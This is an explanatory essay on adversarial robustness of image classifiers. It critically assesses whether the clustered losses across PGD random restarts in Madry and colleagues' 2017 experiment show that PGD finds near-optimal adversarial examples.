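# Do clustered losses across random restarts show that PGD finds near-optimal adversarial examples?

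## PGD, random restarts and the maximum they search for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A standard example is a photograph of a pig. In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show an image classifier that labels the photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. When they add a certain pattern of noise, multiplied by 0.005, the same classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person sees no difference.

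Random noise rarely has this effect. The pattern works because the changes to the pixels all push the model's output in the same direction. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel moves by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each pixel contributes little, but the total can be large because an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels.

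Because a deep network is not linear, an attacker has to search for the pattern, most commonly with projected gradient descent (PGD). It is hard to check whether PGD finds the worst pattern or merely a bad one. The best-known evidence is in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on single images and found that the runs ended at nearly equal losses. Judging that evidence requires knowing exactly what PGD maximizes and what a restart changes.

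### The inner maximization

A classifier with weights θ takes an image x and gives each class a probability. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label and the logarithm is natural. This loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.30 when p is 0.1.

Training holds the images still and changes θ to lower the loss. The attacker holds θ still and changes the image to raise it:

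max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ is the perturbation, a list with one number per pixel, and S is the perturbation set, the changes the attacker may make. In most of this literature S is an ℓ∞ ball, which is actually a box, because each pixel may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for MNIST, handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes whose pixels run from 0 to 255. Robustness inside such a box is a narrow property. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that it does not match real attackers well but defend it because it is precise enough to test.

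The maximization is called "inner" because Mądry and colleagues placed it inside a second problem, choosing θ to minimize the average worst-case loss. Adversarial training puts this into practice by attacking the current network on each batch of training images, then adjusting θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. PGD generates these attacks, so a weak PGD would undermine training as well as testing.

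An attacker wants the network to misclassify an image, but an image is either misclassified or not. As a function of the image, misclassification is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the border between classes, so its gradient gives no direction for the search. Attacks therefore maximize a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that tends to be high when the network is wrong. Examples include cross-entropy and the margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that the two perform about equally well on most networks.

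### One step of PGD on two pixels

PGD starts from some point x⁰ in the box around x and repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The sign function replaces each entry with its sign, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the entry is exactly zero). The step size α sets how far each pixel moves. The projection Π moves any point outside the box to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball, this only means clipping each pixel to its own limits. Implementations also clip to the range of valid pixel values.

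Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20), and ε = 0.10. The first pixel can then range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.10 to 0.30. The run starts at (0.57, 0.24) with a step size of 0.05, and the gradient there is (0.8, −0.1).

- The signs are (+1, −1), so the step leads to (0.62, 0.19).
- The first pixel is now over its limit of 0.60, and the projection sets it back. The second is within its limits and stays. The new point is (0.60, 0.19).
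- To a first approximation the loss has risen by 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.029.

If the signs stay the same, the next two steps give (0.60, 0.14) and then (0.60, 0.10). The second point is a corner of the box, and further steps stay there.

The second pixel moved as far as the first would have, although its gradient was eight times smaller. The sign step is designed to do this because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. A large change in one pixel does not reduce how far another can move, so the best small move changes every pixel by the full step. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the sign step as the steepest direction for the ℓ∞ norm.

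The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. That works if the loss is close to linear across the whole box. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss. The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly inaccurate because the method maximizes the loss. Cevher (2024) calls it incorrect in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, though it can be read as descent on the negative of the loss. Both the name and the method are still in use, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) presents PGD as the direct approach to the inner maximization.

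### Restarts, basins and local maxima

The corner (0.60, 0.10) is a local maximum if no nearby point in the box has a higher loss, and the global maximum if no point in the box does. The loss may keep rising just outside the box, but the attacker isn't allowed to go there. PGD only follows the slope at its current point, so at best, we can expect a single run to find a local maximum.

A run may not even reach a local maximum. With a fixed step size, it can jump back and forth across a peak, or it can run out of steps. The standard MNIST attack of Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01, so each pixel could move at most 0.4 in a box 0.6 wide. Strong attacks may need thousands of steps, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). It is therefore safer to call the place where a run stops its end point, which may or may not be a local maximum.

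A random restart is a new run from a random point in the box. The attacker makes many such runs and keeps the best result. Restarts help when different starting points lead to different end points, as in a simple example from Gowal and colleagues. A linear classifier assigns a single number x to one of three classes, and the attacker may shift x by up to ε either way. The margin loss is V-shaped, with its lowest point at x. A run that starts to the right of x climbs to a local maximum at x + ε, where the classifier is still correct, while a run that starts to the left climbs to another at x − ε, where the classifier is wrong and the attacker has found an adversarial example.

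A local maximum's basin is the set of starting points from which a given attack ends at that maximum. In the example, each basin takes up half of the interval, so one random start succeeds with probability 0.5, and at least one of two succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Gowal and colleagues add a harder variant in which two restarts succeed only 25% of the time, so the basin that leads to success takes up about 13% of the interval. Basins depend on the attack as well as the network, since changing the step size or the surrogate loss may change where the attack ends from the same starting point.

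If an input has only one or two numbers, restarts are unnecessary because one can check the whole box. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, plus all the points between them. Even 100,000 restarts visit only a tiny fraction of it.

PGD is a first-order attack, meaning that it uses only the network's outputs and the gradients of a loss with respect to the input. It is still a first-order attack with random restarts, a different surrogate loss or a better rule for the step size. An exact solver is not, because it uses the network's weights to determine which outputs are possible anywhere in the box.

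### Loss, misclassification and robust accuracy

A PGD run on one image ends at a point with some loss, and the network either misclassifies that point or does not. A correctly classified point can have a higher loss than a misclassified one, as an example in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) shows. In a ten-class version of the example, class 1 is correct. At one point in the box, the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.11, class 2 a probability of 0.09, and each of the others 0.10. It classifies this point correctly, and the cross-entropy is −log 0.11 ≈ 2.21. At another point, it gives class 1 a probability of 0.49 and class 2 a probability of 0.51. It misclassifies this point, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy prefers the first point and misses the adversarial example.

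If the network is right among K classes, the correct class has a probability above 1/K, so the cross-entropy loss is below log K, or 2.30 for ten classes. If the network is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. For ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 therefore isn't enough to tell whether the attack worked. With only two classes, the two bounds are equal, so the loss is enough. The margin loss is enough for any number of classes, because it is positive only when the network is wrong. Finding its *global* maximum, rather than a local one, would therefore determine whether an adversarial example exists.

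Robust accuracy is measured for a network over a whole test set. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in S, so one misclassified point anywhere in the box disqualifies the image. Higher robust accuracy does not guarantee a lower worst-case loss. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one whose robust accuracy is close to zero.

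An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it tries only some of the points in each image's box. If it finds a point that the network misclassifies, the image is not robust. If it finds none, the image counts as robust, even though the attack may have missed one.

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD shows the bound moving. On unaltered digits it was right 98.8% of the time.

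| Steps per run | One run | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

All four figures describe the same network under the same ε, and none of them is its robust accuracy, which is at most 89.3%. The first row shows that for about 3% of the digits, a single run failed but at least one of 20 succeeded. The starting point therefore affected whether the attack succeeded on those digits, however close together the losses may have been.

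A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation in the box works. Croce and colleagues note that the bounds from existing proof methods are often far below the true value, and that exact computation is NP-hard for ℓp balls even with single-layer networks. Most published robustness figures are therefore upper bounds from attacks. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warn in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a network may come to score well against the attack while its true worst-case performance stays bad.

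For a single image, the highest loss among all the end points is a lower bound on the maximum over the box, since each end point lies in the box. More restarts can raise this bound but never lower it. If run after run ends at almost the same loss and the bound stops rising, that may suggest the search has reached the maximum. How close is that loss to the highest possible?

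## The 2017 experiment: separate end points with nearly equal losses

Mądry and colleagues write that one would expect the inner maximization to be intractable. In their restart experiment, they compared both the losses and the positions at which the runs ended.

### Two million runs on ten images

The experiment used five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, it compared a standard network, trained only on unaltered images, with an adversarially trained one. On each network, PGD ran from 100,000 random starting points around each image, for two million runs in all. Each pixel's initial change was drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, and each run continued until the loss stopped rising. The first version of the paper plotted only 200 restarts and mentioned that the result also held for about 100,000. Later versions plot the full number.

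The main result is a histogram of final losses for each image and network. Each histogram is narrow, and the authors report no "extreme outliers". The logarithmic vertical axis makes their report more convincing because it would show even one stray run among 100,000, which would be invisible on a linear scale.

The horizontal axis is less helpful. Both networks share it, and it runs from 0 to 160 for MNIST and from 0 to 100 for CIFAR-10 because the standard networks reach losses that large. At a loss of 100, the network gives the correct class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an attacker gains nothing from finding a higher maximum.

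The adversarially trained networks, which are the interesting case, have far smaller losses. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the axes for these networks reach only about 6 on MNIST and 2.5 on CIFAR-10. On the shared axis of the MNIST histograms, the range from 0 to 6 takes up less than 4% of the width. The network assigns the correct digit a probability of 0.37 at a loss of 1 and less than 0.01 at a loss of 5, yet runs ending at these two losses would be almost indistinguishable on the histograms. The histograms do rule out a stray run with a loss of, say, 50, but they are too coarse to show the differences that would matter to an attacker, and Mądry and colleagues give no range, standard deviation or other measure of spread.

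The plots of 20 runs show the loss over 100 iterations from random starts around the same image. From every start, the loss climbs in a similar way and flattens out after a small number of steps. The paper describes the final losses as "fairly clustered, especially on CIFAR10", which suggests that they vary more on MNIST.

The final loss varies a lot from image to image. In the plots for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the loss axis runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.5 for one image but only from 0.2 to 0.3 for another. At a loss of 0.3, the network still gives the correct class a probability of 0.74, so all 20 runs on the second image failed. Their similar losses don't show whether the image has an adversarial example that they all missed.

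Ten images is also a very small sample. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, restarts changed the outcome for only about 3% of digits. If the five MNIST digits in the histograms were chosen at random, there was only about a 13% chance that they included even one such digit. The histograms could therefore look reassuring even if restarts gave quite different results on a few percent of digits.

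### Distances and angles between end points

Equal losses show that many peaks have similar heights only if the runs reached separate peaks. Runs that ended at the same point, or on the same flat-topped peak, would have equal losses anyway. Mądry and colleagues therefore measured the straight-line (ℓ2) distance and the angle between pairs of end points. The distances were close to the expected distance between two random points in the box, and the angles were close to 90°.

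They print no figures for either, but the expected distance is easy to work out. Take two points drawn uniformly from the box. In any one pixel, each point's change from the original image has mean zero and variance ε²/3, so the squared difference between the two changes is 2ε²/3 on average. Adding this up over d pixels and taking the square root gives

distance ≈ ε√(2d/3)

For MNIST, with d = 784 and ε = 0.3, this is about 6.9. The distance varies little from pair to pair because there are so many pixels, and about 95% of random pairs are between 6.6 and 7.1 apart.

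Two random corners of the box are much farther apart. Each pixel differs by 2ε half the time and matches the other half, so the average squared difference per pixel is 2ε² and the distance is about ε√(2d), or 11.9. Both calculations ignore the limits on pixel values. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black and can only get brighter, so clipping to valid values would shrink both distances.

Sign steps tend to drive pixels to their limits, so the corners are a useful comparison. If every pixel had reached a limit and different runs had gone to unrelated corners, the distances would be near 11.9. Two corners can be 6.9 apart if they agree in five sixths of the pixels, but then the angle between the two perturbations is about 48°. A distance near 6.9 and an angle near 90° require much smaller perturbations than those at the corners. On average, at most about a third of the pixels can have moved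 by the full ε.

One plausible reason so many pixels stopped short is that their gradients were exactly zero. PGD leaves such a pixel at its random starting value.

The adversarially trained MNIST network has many such pixels. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and that each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales the image and sets everything below a threshold to zero, so changing a pixel that stays below the threshold doesn't affect the filter's output. The next layer keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. An image of 784 pixels has 196 such blocks, so three filters can pass a gradient to at most 588 pixels at each step. At least 196 pixels therefore don't change at that step, though which ones may vary from step to step.

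Pixels like these can make two end points look far apart even when the runs have climbed the same peak. Suppose that only 39 of the 784 pixels affected the loss, that every run pushed those 39 to the same limits, and that the other 745 kept their random starting values. All runs would have climbed the same peak, yet their end points would lie about 6.7 apart, at an angle of about 82°, compared with 6.9 and 90° for two random points. A real network will be less tidy, but both figures could be described as "close to" the random values. The distances therefore show that the end points are different images, but not that they belong to different peaks.

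### The loss between two end points

Later versions of the paper add a test that deals with most of this problem. It measures the loss along the straight line between two end points A and B, at the points (1 − t)A + tB for t from 0 to 1. All of these points are inside the box. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss along this line is convex, highest at the two ends and lower in between.

In the invented case above, A and B would differ only in pixels that have no effect, so the loss would be the same all along the line, with no dip. A dip means that the two end points differ in pixels that do affect the loss, and that averaging the two perturbations gives an attacker a lower loss than using either one alone. Even so, the loss everywhere on the line was considerably higher than at a random point in the box, so the end points are not isolated peaks surrounded by harmless images, at least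 in the directions of other end points.

Some of the convexity follows from the type of network. The MNIST network's scores are piecewise linear in the image, and cross-entropy is convex wherever the scores are linear. The architecture doesn't guarantee convexity across many pieces, so that is a real observation, but its strength depends on details missing from the paper. The paper describes the loss in the middle as lower "by a constant factor" without giving the factor, and it doesn't report how many pairs were tested or on which images. The number of possible pairs ranges from 190 for 20 end points to about five billion for 100,000.

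A dip in loss along the straight line between two end points also doesn't rule out another path that avoids the dip. Similarly, a straight line between the two ends of a horseshoe-shaped mountain ridge crosses lower ground, but a walker could follow the ridge without descending.

Researchers have found something similar in network training, which searches over weights for a low loss. The loss is often very high at the midpoint of a straight line between two independently trained networks, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026). But Draxler and colleagues found paths between trained networks along which the loss is essentially flat, and Garipov and colleagues found that two straight segments joined at a bend often suffice, according to *Model Merging* (2026).

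Mądry and colleagues do not report searching for curved paths of high loss between adversarial examples. If such paths exist, many of the 100,000 runs may have ended at different points on one long ridge. Their nearly equal losses would then be less surprising than if the runs had ended on separate peaks.

Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, which also supports the view that the runs found different solutions. To a first approximation, these perturbations should have lowered the loss, so PGD must have followed a curved surface to reach them. Leftover random values in pixels with zero gradient at the original image cannot explain this, because those pixels add nothing to the inner product. Perturbations also lined up less with this gradient as their size increased. Both findings were taken as evidence that the adversarial examples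 around an image are more varied than the single linear subspace proposed by an earlier theory.

All of these measurements were taken at the points where PGD stopped. Mądry and colleagues call these points local maxima but report no test that they are. Checking the gradient at each pixel would be a simple test. At a local maximum where the loss is smooth, a pixel with a positive gradient must be at its upper limit and one with a negative gradient at its lower limit, because otherwise moving the pixel could raise the loss. Any pixel between its limits must have a gradient of zero. Counting the pixels that break this rule would show how far a run is from finished. A flat loss curve is weaker evidence, since it also appears when a run jumps back and forth across a peak. In that case, the true peaks would be somewhat higher than the histograms suggest.

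### The comparison with training losses

Mądry and colleagues remark that their result echoes a "folklore belief" that networks are trainable because the loss, as a function of the weights, has many local minima with very similar values. They cite no source for this belief. The best-known attempt to explain it is *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014). *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) counts that paper among the earliest works to suggest that larger networks have simpler loss landscapes. Choromanska and colleagues note that several researchers had already seen large networks perform about equally well across repeated training runs.

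Their experiment has much the same design as the PGD one. They shrank the MNIST digits to 10 × 10 pixels and trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer, each from a different random start, for hidden layers of 25 to 500 units. They then plotted the final losses on test data. Small networks often got stuck in poor minima. The spread of losses narrowed as the networks grew, even after the losses were rescaled to make the sizes comparable.

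They also ran a kind of check that is missing for PGD. For networks with up to 100 hidden units, they computed the curvature of the loss in every direction at each solution. At a true minimum, the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction. At their solutions, it curved downward in at most about 1% of directions, so the runs had ended at or very close to minima.

To explain the clustering, Choromanska and colleagues used a model from physics, the spherical spin glass, which describes a magnet whose atoms are irregularly aligned. In a large spin glass, almost all local minima lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and the number outside the band shrinks exponentially as the spin glass grows. Applying this result to neural networks requires several assumptions, such as treating inputs as independent when they are not, and the authors concede that some may be unrealistic.

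The explanation may not carry over to attacks. The clustering in the model gets tighter as the number of variables grows. In training, the variables are the weights, so a larger network has more of them. An attack changes the pixels instead, and an MNIST digit has 784 of them regardless of the network's size.

Later work also weakened the folklore belief. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues proved that ordinary networks have bad local minima and found some by changing the starting point. With a standard start, their network reached a training loss of 0.006 on CIFAR-10. When they started it from weights that imitate a linear classifier, the loss stayed at 1.57. When they drew its initial bias parameters from a very wide range, the loss ended at 2.32, about that of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. They conclude that training usually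 avoids bad minima because researchers have refined the starting points and optimizers over many years. Clustered results can therefore reflect how the starts were chosen as much as the loss landscape. In the PGD experiment, all 100,000 starts around an image came from the same uniform distribution.

Even where the belief holds, it is less reassuring about attacks than about training. A trained network needs to do well on new data, and any of many good minima will achieve that. Choromanska and colleagues even argue that the global minimum is not worth finding, because it often leads to overfitting. The inner maximization is meant to find the worst case, so a single higher peak matters even if all the other peaks are the same height.

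In the spin-glass model, repeated searches can agree and still miss the optimum. When Choromanska and colleagues simulated the model from 1,000 random starts, the results for large systems clustered near the upper edge of the band. The global minimum is at the lower edge, and reaching it from a typical local minimum takes exponentially long.

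## The argument from clustered losses to a universal first-order attack

Mądry and colleagues took the clustered losses as evidence that PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks. That could mean at least four things:

- More PGD restarts on the same image will gain the attacker little.
- No first-order attack will reach a much higher loss than PGD.
- PGD comes close to the highest loss anywhere in the box.
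- A network that is robust to PGD is robust to every first-order attack.

If PGD comes close to the highest loss in the box, then no attack of any kind can find a much higher one, and neither can more restarts. The reverse doesn't hold, since restarts can stop helping while PGD is still far below the maximum. The claim about robust networks concerns labels rather than losses, so it requires a further step from losses to labels.

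### What the authors claimed

Mądry and colleagues assert only their observation that restarts gain little. They explicitly conjecture that an attacker who uses only input gradients "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD".

Madry et al. do not claim that PGD finds the global maximum. They write that their experiment does "not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value", though it suggests that such maxima would be hard to find with first-order methods. In an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, they concede that they cannot compute global maximizers because PGD converges to local maxima.

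Mądry and colleagues are less careful elsewhere. The conference version describes PGD as reliably producing examples of "(near) maximal loss", which a reader could easily take to mean the global maximum. They also motivate adversarial training by noting that a small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network. That guarantee depends on the true maximum, so a small loss under PGD provides it only if PGD has come close to that maximum.

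On robust networks, the paper first offers an "intriguing view" in which robustness to PGD yields robustness to all first-order attacks. It then states flatly that a network robust to PGD will withstand a range of attacks that "encompasses all current approaches". The second claim excludes first-order attacks not yet invented, but includes existing attacks that are not first-order.

### What has to be true

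If 100,000 runs on an image all ended in a narrow range of losses, most of another 100,000 runs from the same distribution will end in that range too. The claim about restarts therefore needs hardly any assumptions for that image. The stronger claims need at least five assumptions, which the paper doesn't list.

The argument requires the end points to be local maxima, or nearly so. If the runs stall below the peaks, the clustering only shows where PGD stops, and an attack that climbs further from the same starts could beat every run. The runs in the histograms continued until the loss stopped rising, but the accuracy tests used a fixed number of steps, and more steps strengthened the attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was right 50.0% of the time under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Somewhat reassuringly, Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding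 Stationary Points II*, note that gradient descent on a smooth function reaches a point with almost no slope in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the number of variables. But PGD takes sign steps, the loss of these networks isn't smooth everywhere, and a point with almost no slope need not be a peak.

The random starts also have to be a fair sample of the points where PGD could start. The chance that a uniform start leads to a given maximum is proportional to the volume of that maximum's basin, so uniform starts will rarely find a high maximum with a tiny basin. They also vary little in their distance from the original image. Before clipping to valid pixel values, about 95% of uniform starts around an MNIST digit are between 4.7 and 5.0 away in straight-line distance, while the corners of the box are 8.4 away. If PGD reaches a higher maximum from a corner, or from an adversarial example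 made for another network, 100,000 uniform starts could easily miss it.

The argument requires other first-order attacks to reach the same kind of maxima. The experiment used 100,000 starting points but only one attack, and a different step rule or surrogate loss may lead to maxima that PGD misses. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) compares a PGD-type attack with a conjugate-gradient attack, which combines each new gradient with earlier directions of movement. The PGD-type attack tended to keep moving toward the same local optimum, and the points it visited were closer together. The conjugate-gradient attack succeeded about as often with one run of 500 steps as with five runs of 100 steps from different starts. The variety in the points it visits therefore seems to come from its step directions, and restarting PGD may not be a good substitute for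 changing those directions.

The argument assumes that attacks reaching similar losses are similarly successful at causing misclassification. This fails when the losses are near the threshold for misclassification. A rise in cross-entropy from 0.68 to 0.70 lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.507 to 0.497, which changes the predicted label if one other class has all the remaining probability. The assumption is safer when every run fails by a wide margin. On the CIFAR-10 image whose 20 runs ended at losses of at most about 0.3, another attack would have to raise the loss by at least 0.39 to cause a misclassification. That would more than double the loss, which would almost certainly count as finding a significantly better maximum.

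Finally, the argument assumes that five images represent a test set of 10,000, but a sample that small could easily miss the images on which restarts matter. It also assumes that the two networks tested per dataset are typical, which is probably the bigger assumption because the conjecture isn't restricted to a particular kind of network.

### Gradients without a budget

Suppose one maximum in the box is far higher than the rest and its basin takes up a trillionth of the volume. The chance that 100,000 random restarts find it is about one in ten million. But an attacker who happens to start inside this basin and follows the gradient uphill in small steps reaches the global maximum using only gradients.

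This is a first-order attack by the usual definitions. Carmon and colleagues allow a deterministic first-order method to choose each new point as any function of the values and gradients it has already received. It has received none when it chooses its first point, so it may start anywhere. The definition in *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026) also allows this.

Taken literally, the conjecture holds only for images where PGD already gets close to the global maximum, and the authors say they haven't shown that PGD gets this close.

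Optimization theorists discount lucky starting points by fixing the method first and then looking for the function on which it does worst, so a start that suits one function is no help in general. This is a sensible way to judge general-purpose optimizers, but it makes less sense for security, because an attacker who has the network can study it before choosing where to start.

An attacker could also succeed without luck by evaluating the network on a fine grid of points covering the whole box, using only its outputs. Nobody could finish such a search even for an MNIST digit, but it still counts as a first-order attack because the definition limits only the information an attacker may use, not the amount of computation.

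The conjecture is more sensible if it means that no attacker can use gradients to find a much better maximum with a reasonable amount of computation. That could be true even if isolated maxima exist. But it's unclear how much computation is reasonable. At 100 steps per run, 100,000 restarts already take ten million gradient evaluations for a single image. Mądry and colleagues don't say whether an attack that needs that many, or ten times as many, would count against the conjecture.

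General results on optimization don't settle this. In *First Order Methods take Exponential Time to Converge to Global Minimizers*, Kesari and Honorio (2020) construct functions of d variables with 2ᵈ wells of random depth. Finding the deepest well with certainty requires finding all of them, and they conclude that any first-order method can need exponential time. Negating these functions turns the wells into peaks, so a high maximum could be out of reach of every first-order attack. However, they designed these functions to be difficult, and trained networks may not resemble them. The result also applies to all first-order methods, so it gives no reason to think that PGD does as well as the best of them.

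### The comparison with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues liken their first-order adversary to the polynomially bounded adversary of cryptography, an attacker whose computing time may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The comparison is apt in one important respect, since security doesn't require attacks to be impossible. With unlimited time, anyone can break a cipher that encrypts long messages with a short key, yet people rely on such ciphers because breaking them would take too long. Similarly, a network could have adversarial examples around most images and still be safe in practice if nobody could find them.

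But cryptographers have to be much more specific about the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness through a game. A challenger trains a classifier and draws a fresh test example. The attacker may query the classifier and wins by returning a misclassified version of the example within an allowed distance. The whole game depends on a size parameter n. The classifier is robust if no attacker of size polynomial in n can beat some base rate of success by more than a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/nᵏ for every k. Within the size limit, the attacker may use any algorithm.

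The conjecture about PGD has no such growing parameter. An MNIST network always has 784 inputs, so "polynomial" has no meaning for it. A fixed limit, such as a billion gradient evaluations, would work instead, but Mądry and colleagues set none. Restricting the attacker to gradients is a poor replacement because it excludes a solver that reads the weights and finishes in a minute, but allows a grid search that would never finish.

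They justify the restriction on practical grounds, pointing out that researchers understand little about the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems but solve most of them with first-order methods. This fairly describes the tools people were using, but an attacker has no reason to stick to them if something else works better.

The conjecture also lacks a hardness result. Cryptographers often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem they believe is infeasible. Garg and colleagues do this for a classifier by attaching a digital signature to every input. The classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match, so an attacker who alters the input must also forge a signature, which is infeasible under standard assumptions but possible with unlimited time. A classifier can therefore have adversarial examples that no realistic attacker will find. The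 protection here comes from the signatures, though, and a network trained against PGD has nothing comparable.

Garg and colleagues also prove a kind of converse. If unlimited attackers beat efficient ones by more than a negligible margin, then it is possible to generate logical formulas whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find. An unconditional proof of such a gap would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, so it would be unfair to demand one from an experimental paper. It would be more reasonable to ask for a proof that rests on a standard hardness assumption, but they leave open whether even that is possible for practical tasks such as image classification.

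Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove a theorem that, unlike the 2017 conjecture, specifies how much computation the attacker and defender each have. Ignoring constants, every classification task that a learner can solve with limited resources has either an attack of size S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or a defence of size S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S (if S is a trillion, √S is a million). The theorem doesn't determine which case applies to a given task, and it isn't specific to PGD.

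### The other attacks in the authors' tests

Mądry and colleagues also argue that if PGD is as good as any first-order attack, a network trained to resist PGD should resist the others too, and in their tests it did. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. Each attack is a single run unless marked otherwise, and a dash means they report no such test.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
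|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD on the loss of Carlini and Wagner | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 93.2% (40 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| Targeted attack | 92.7% (40 steps) | – |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 20 restarts | 89.3% (100 steps) | – |
| Best attack transferred from another network | 95.4% | 64.2% |

On both datasets, PGD on cross-entropy produces the lowest accuracy. This supports the conjecture, because the networks were trained against that attack and one might expect an unfamiliar one to do better. By contrast, a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Resistance to one first-order attack therefore doesn't carry over to all others, although the networks trained against PGD showed no such collapse under any attack in the table.

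However, the attacks are closely related to PGD. FGSM is a single gradient-sign step. For the attack named after Carlini and Wagner, Mądry and colleagues took only the loss function and optimized it with PGD. The transferred attacks apply the same methods to another network and reuse the resulting images, without any gradients from the target. They should be weaker whether or not the conjecture is true, so the networks' resistance to them is little evidence for it. The results therefore show that changing the loss didn't help much, but they are hardly a test of other search methods.

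The comparison on MNIST is also uneven, because only PGD on cross-entropy got 100 steps and 20 restarts. When both attacks got one run of 40 steps, the targeted attack did better than PGD by half a percentage point.

Two attacks that leave similar accuracies may also fool the network on different digits. On MNIST, single runs of PGD with the two losses left accuracies of 93.2% and 94.0%. If the stronger run fooled the network on every digit that the weaker one did, an attacker who tried both would still leave accuracy at 93.2%. If the runs overlapped only on the 1.2% of digits that the network gets wrong without an attack, trying both would leave it at 88.4%. The overlap is probably large, but Mądry and colleagues don't report it.

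Madry et al. got more independent evidence by inviting other researchers to attack their networks without access to the weights. The best of about fifteen submissions for MNIST reduced accuracy to roughly 93%, compared with 95.4% for their own best transferred attack. The submissions targeted a separately trained network, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the outside researchers do seem to have found something that the original attacks missed. On CIFAR-10, no submission reduced accuracy below the 64% that their own attack had reached.

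## What a sample of restarts says about maxima it never reached

Mądry and colleagues conceded that an image could have isolated maxima with a much higher loss than any their restarts found. The restarts give a fairly tight upper bound on the size of such a maximum's basin, but no bound on its loss.

### A limit on volume

For a given loss v, let q be the fraction of the box from which PGD ends above v. The probability that N independent, uniformly random starts all miss this region is (1 − q)ᴺ, or about e^(−qN) for small q, which is 0.05 when qN = 3. So if q were larger than 3/N, at least one run would end above v with more than 95% probability. If none does, then q is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For N = 100,000, that is 0.003% of the box.

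The bound still holds when v is the best loss among the same runs, as it usually is. If all possible starting points are ranked by their final loss, more than a share q of them can lead to a higher loss than the best run only if every run started outside the top share q. The probability of that is again at most (1 − q)ᴺ.

The same formula can set the number of restarts in advance. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (de Amorim, 2026) describes a rule by Corominas that does this. K-means++ sorts data points into groups, and people restart it because, like PGD, it can get stuck at a poor local optimum. If at least 1% of starts lead to an improvement, 299 restarts have a 95% chance of finding one.

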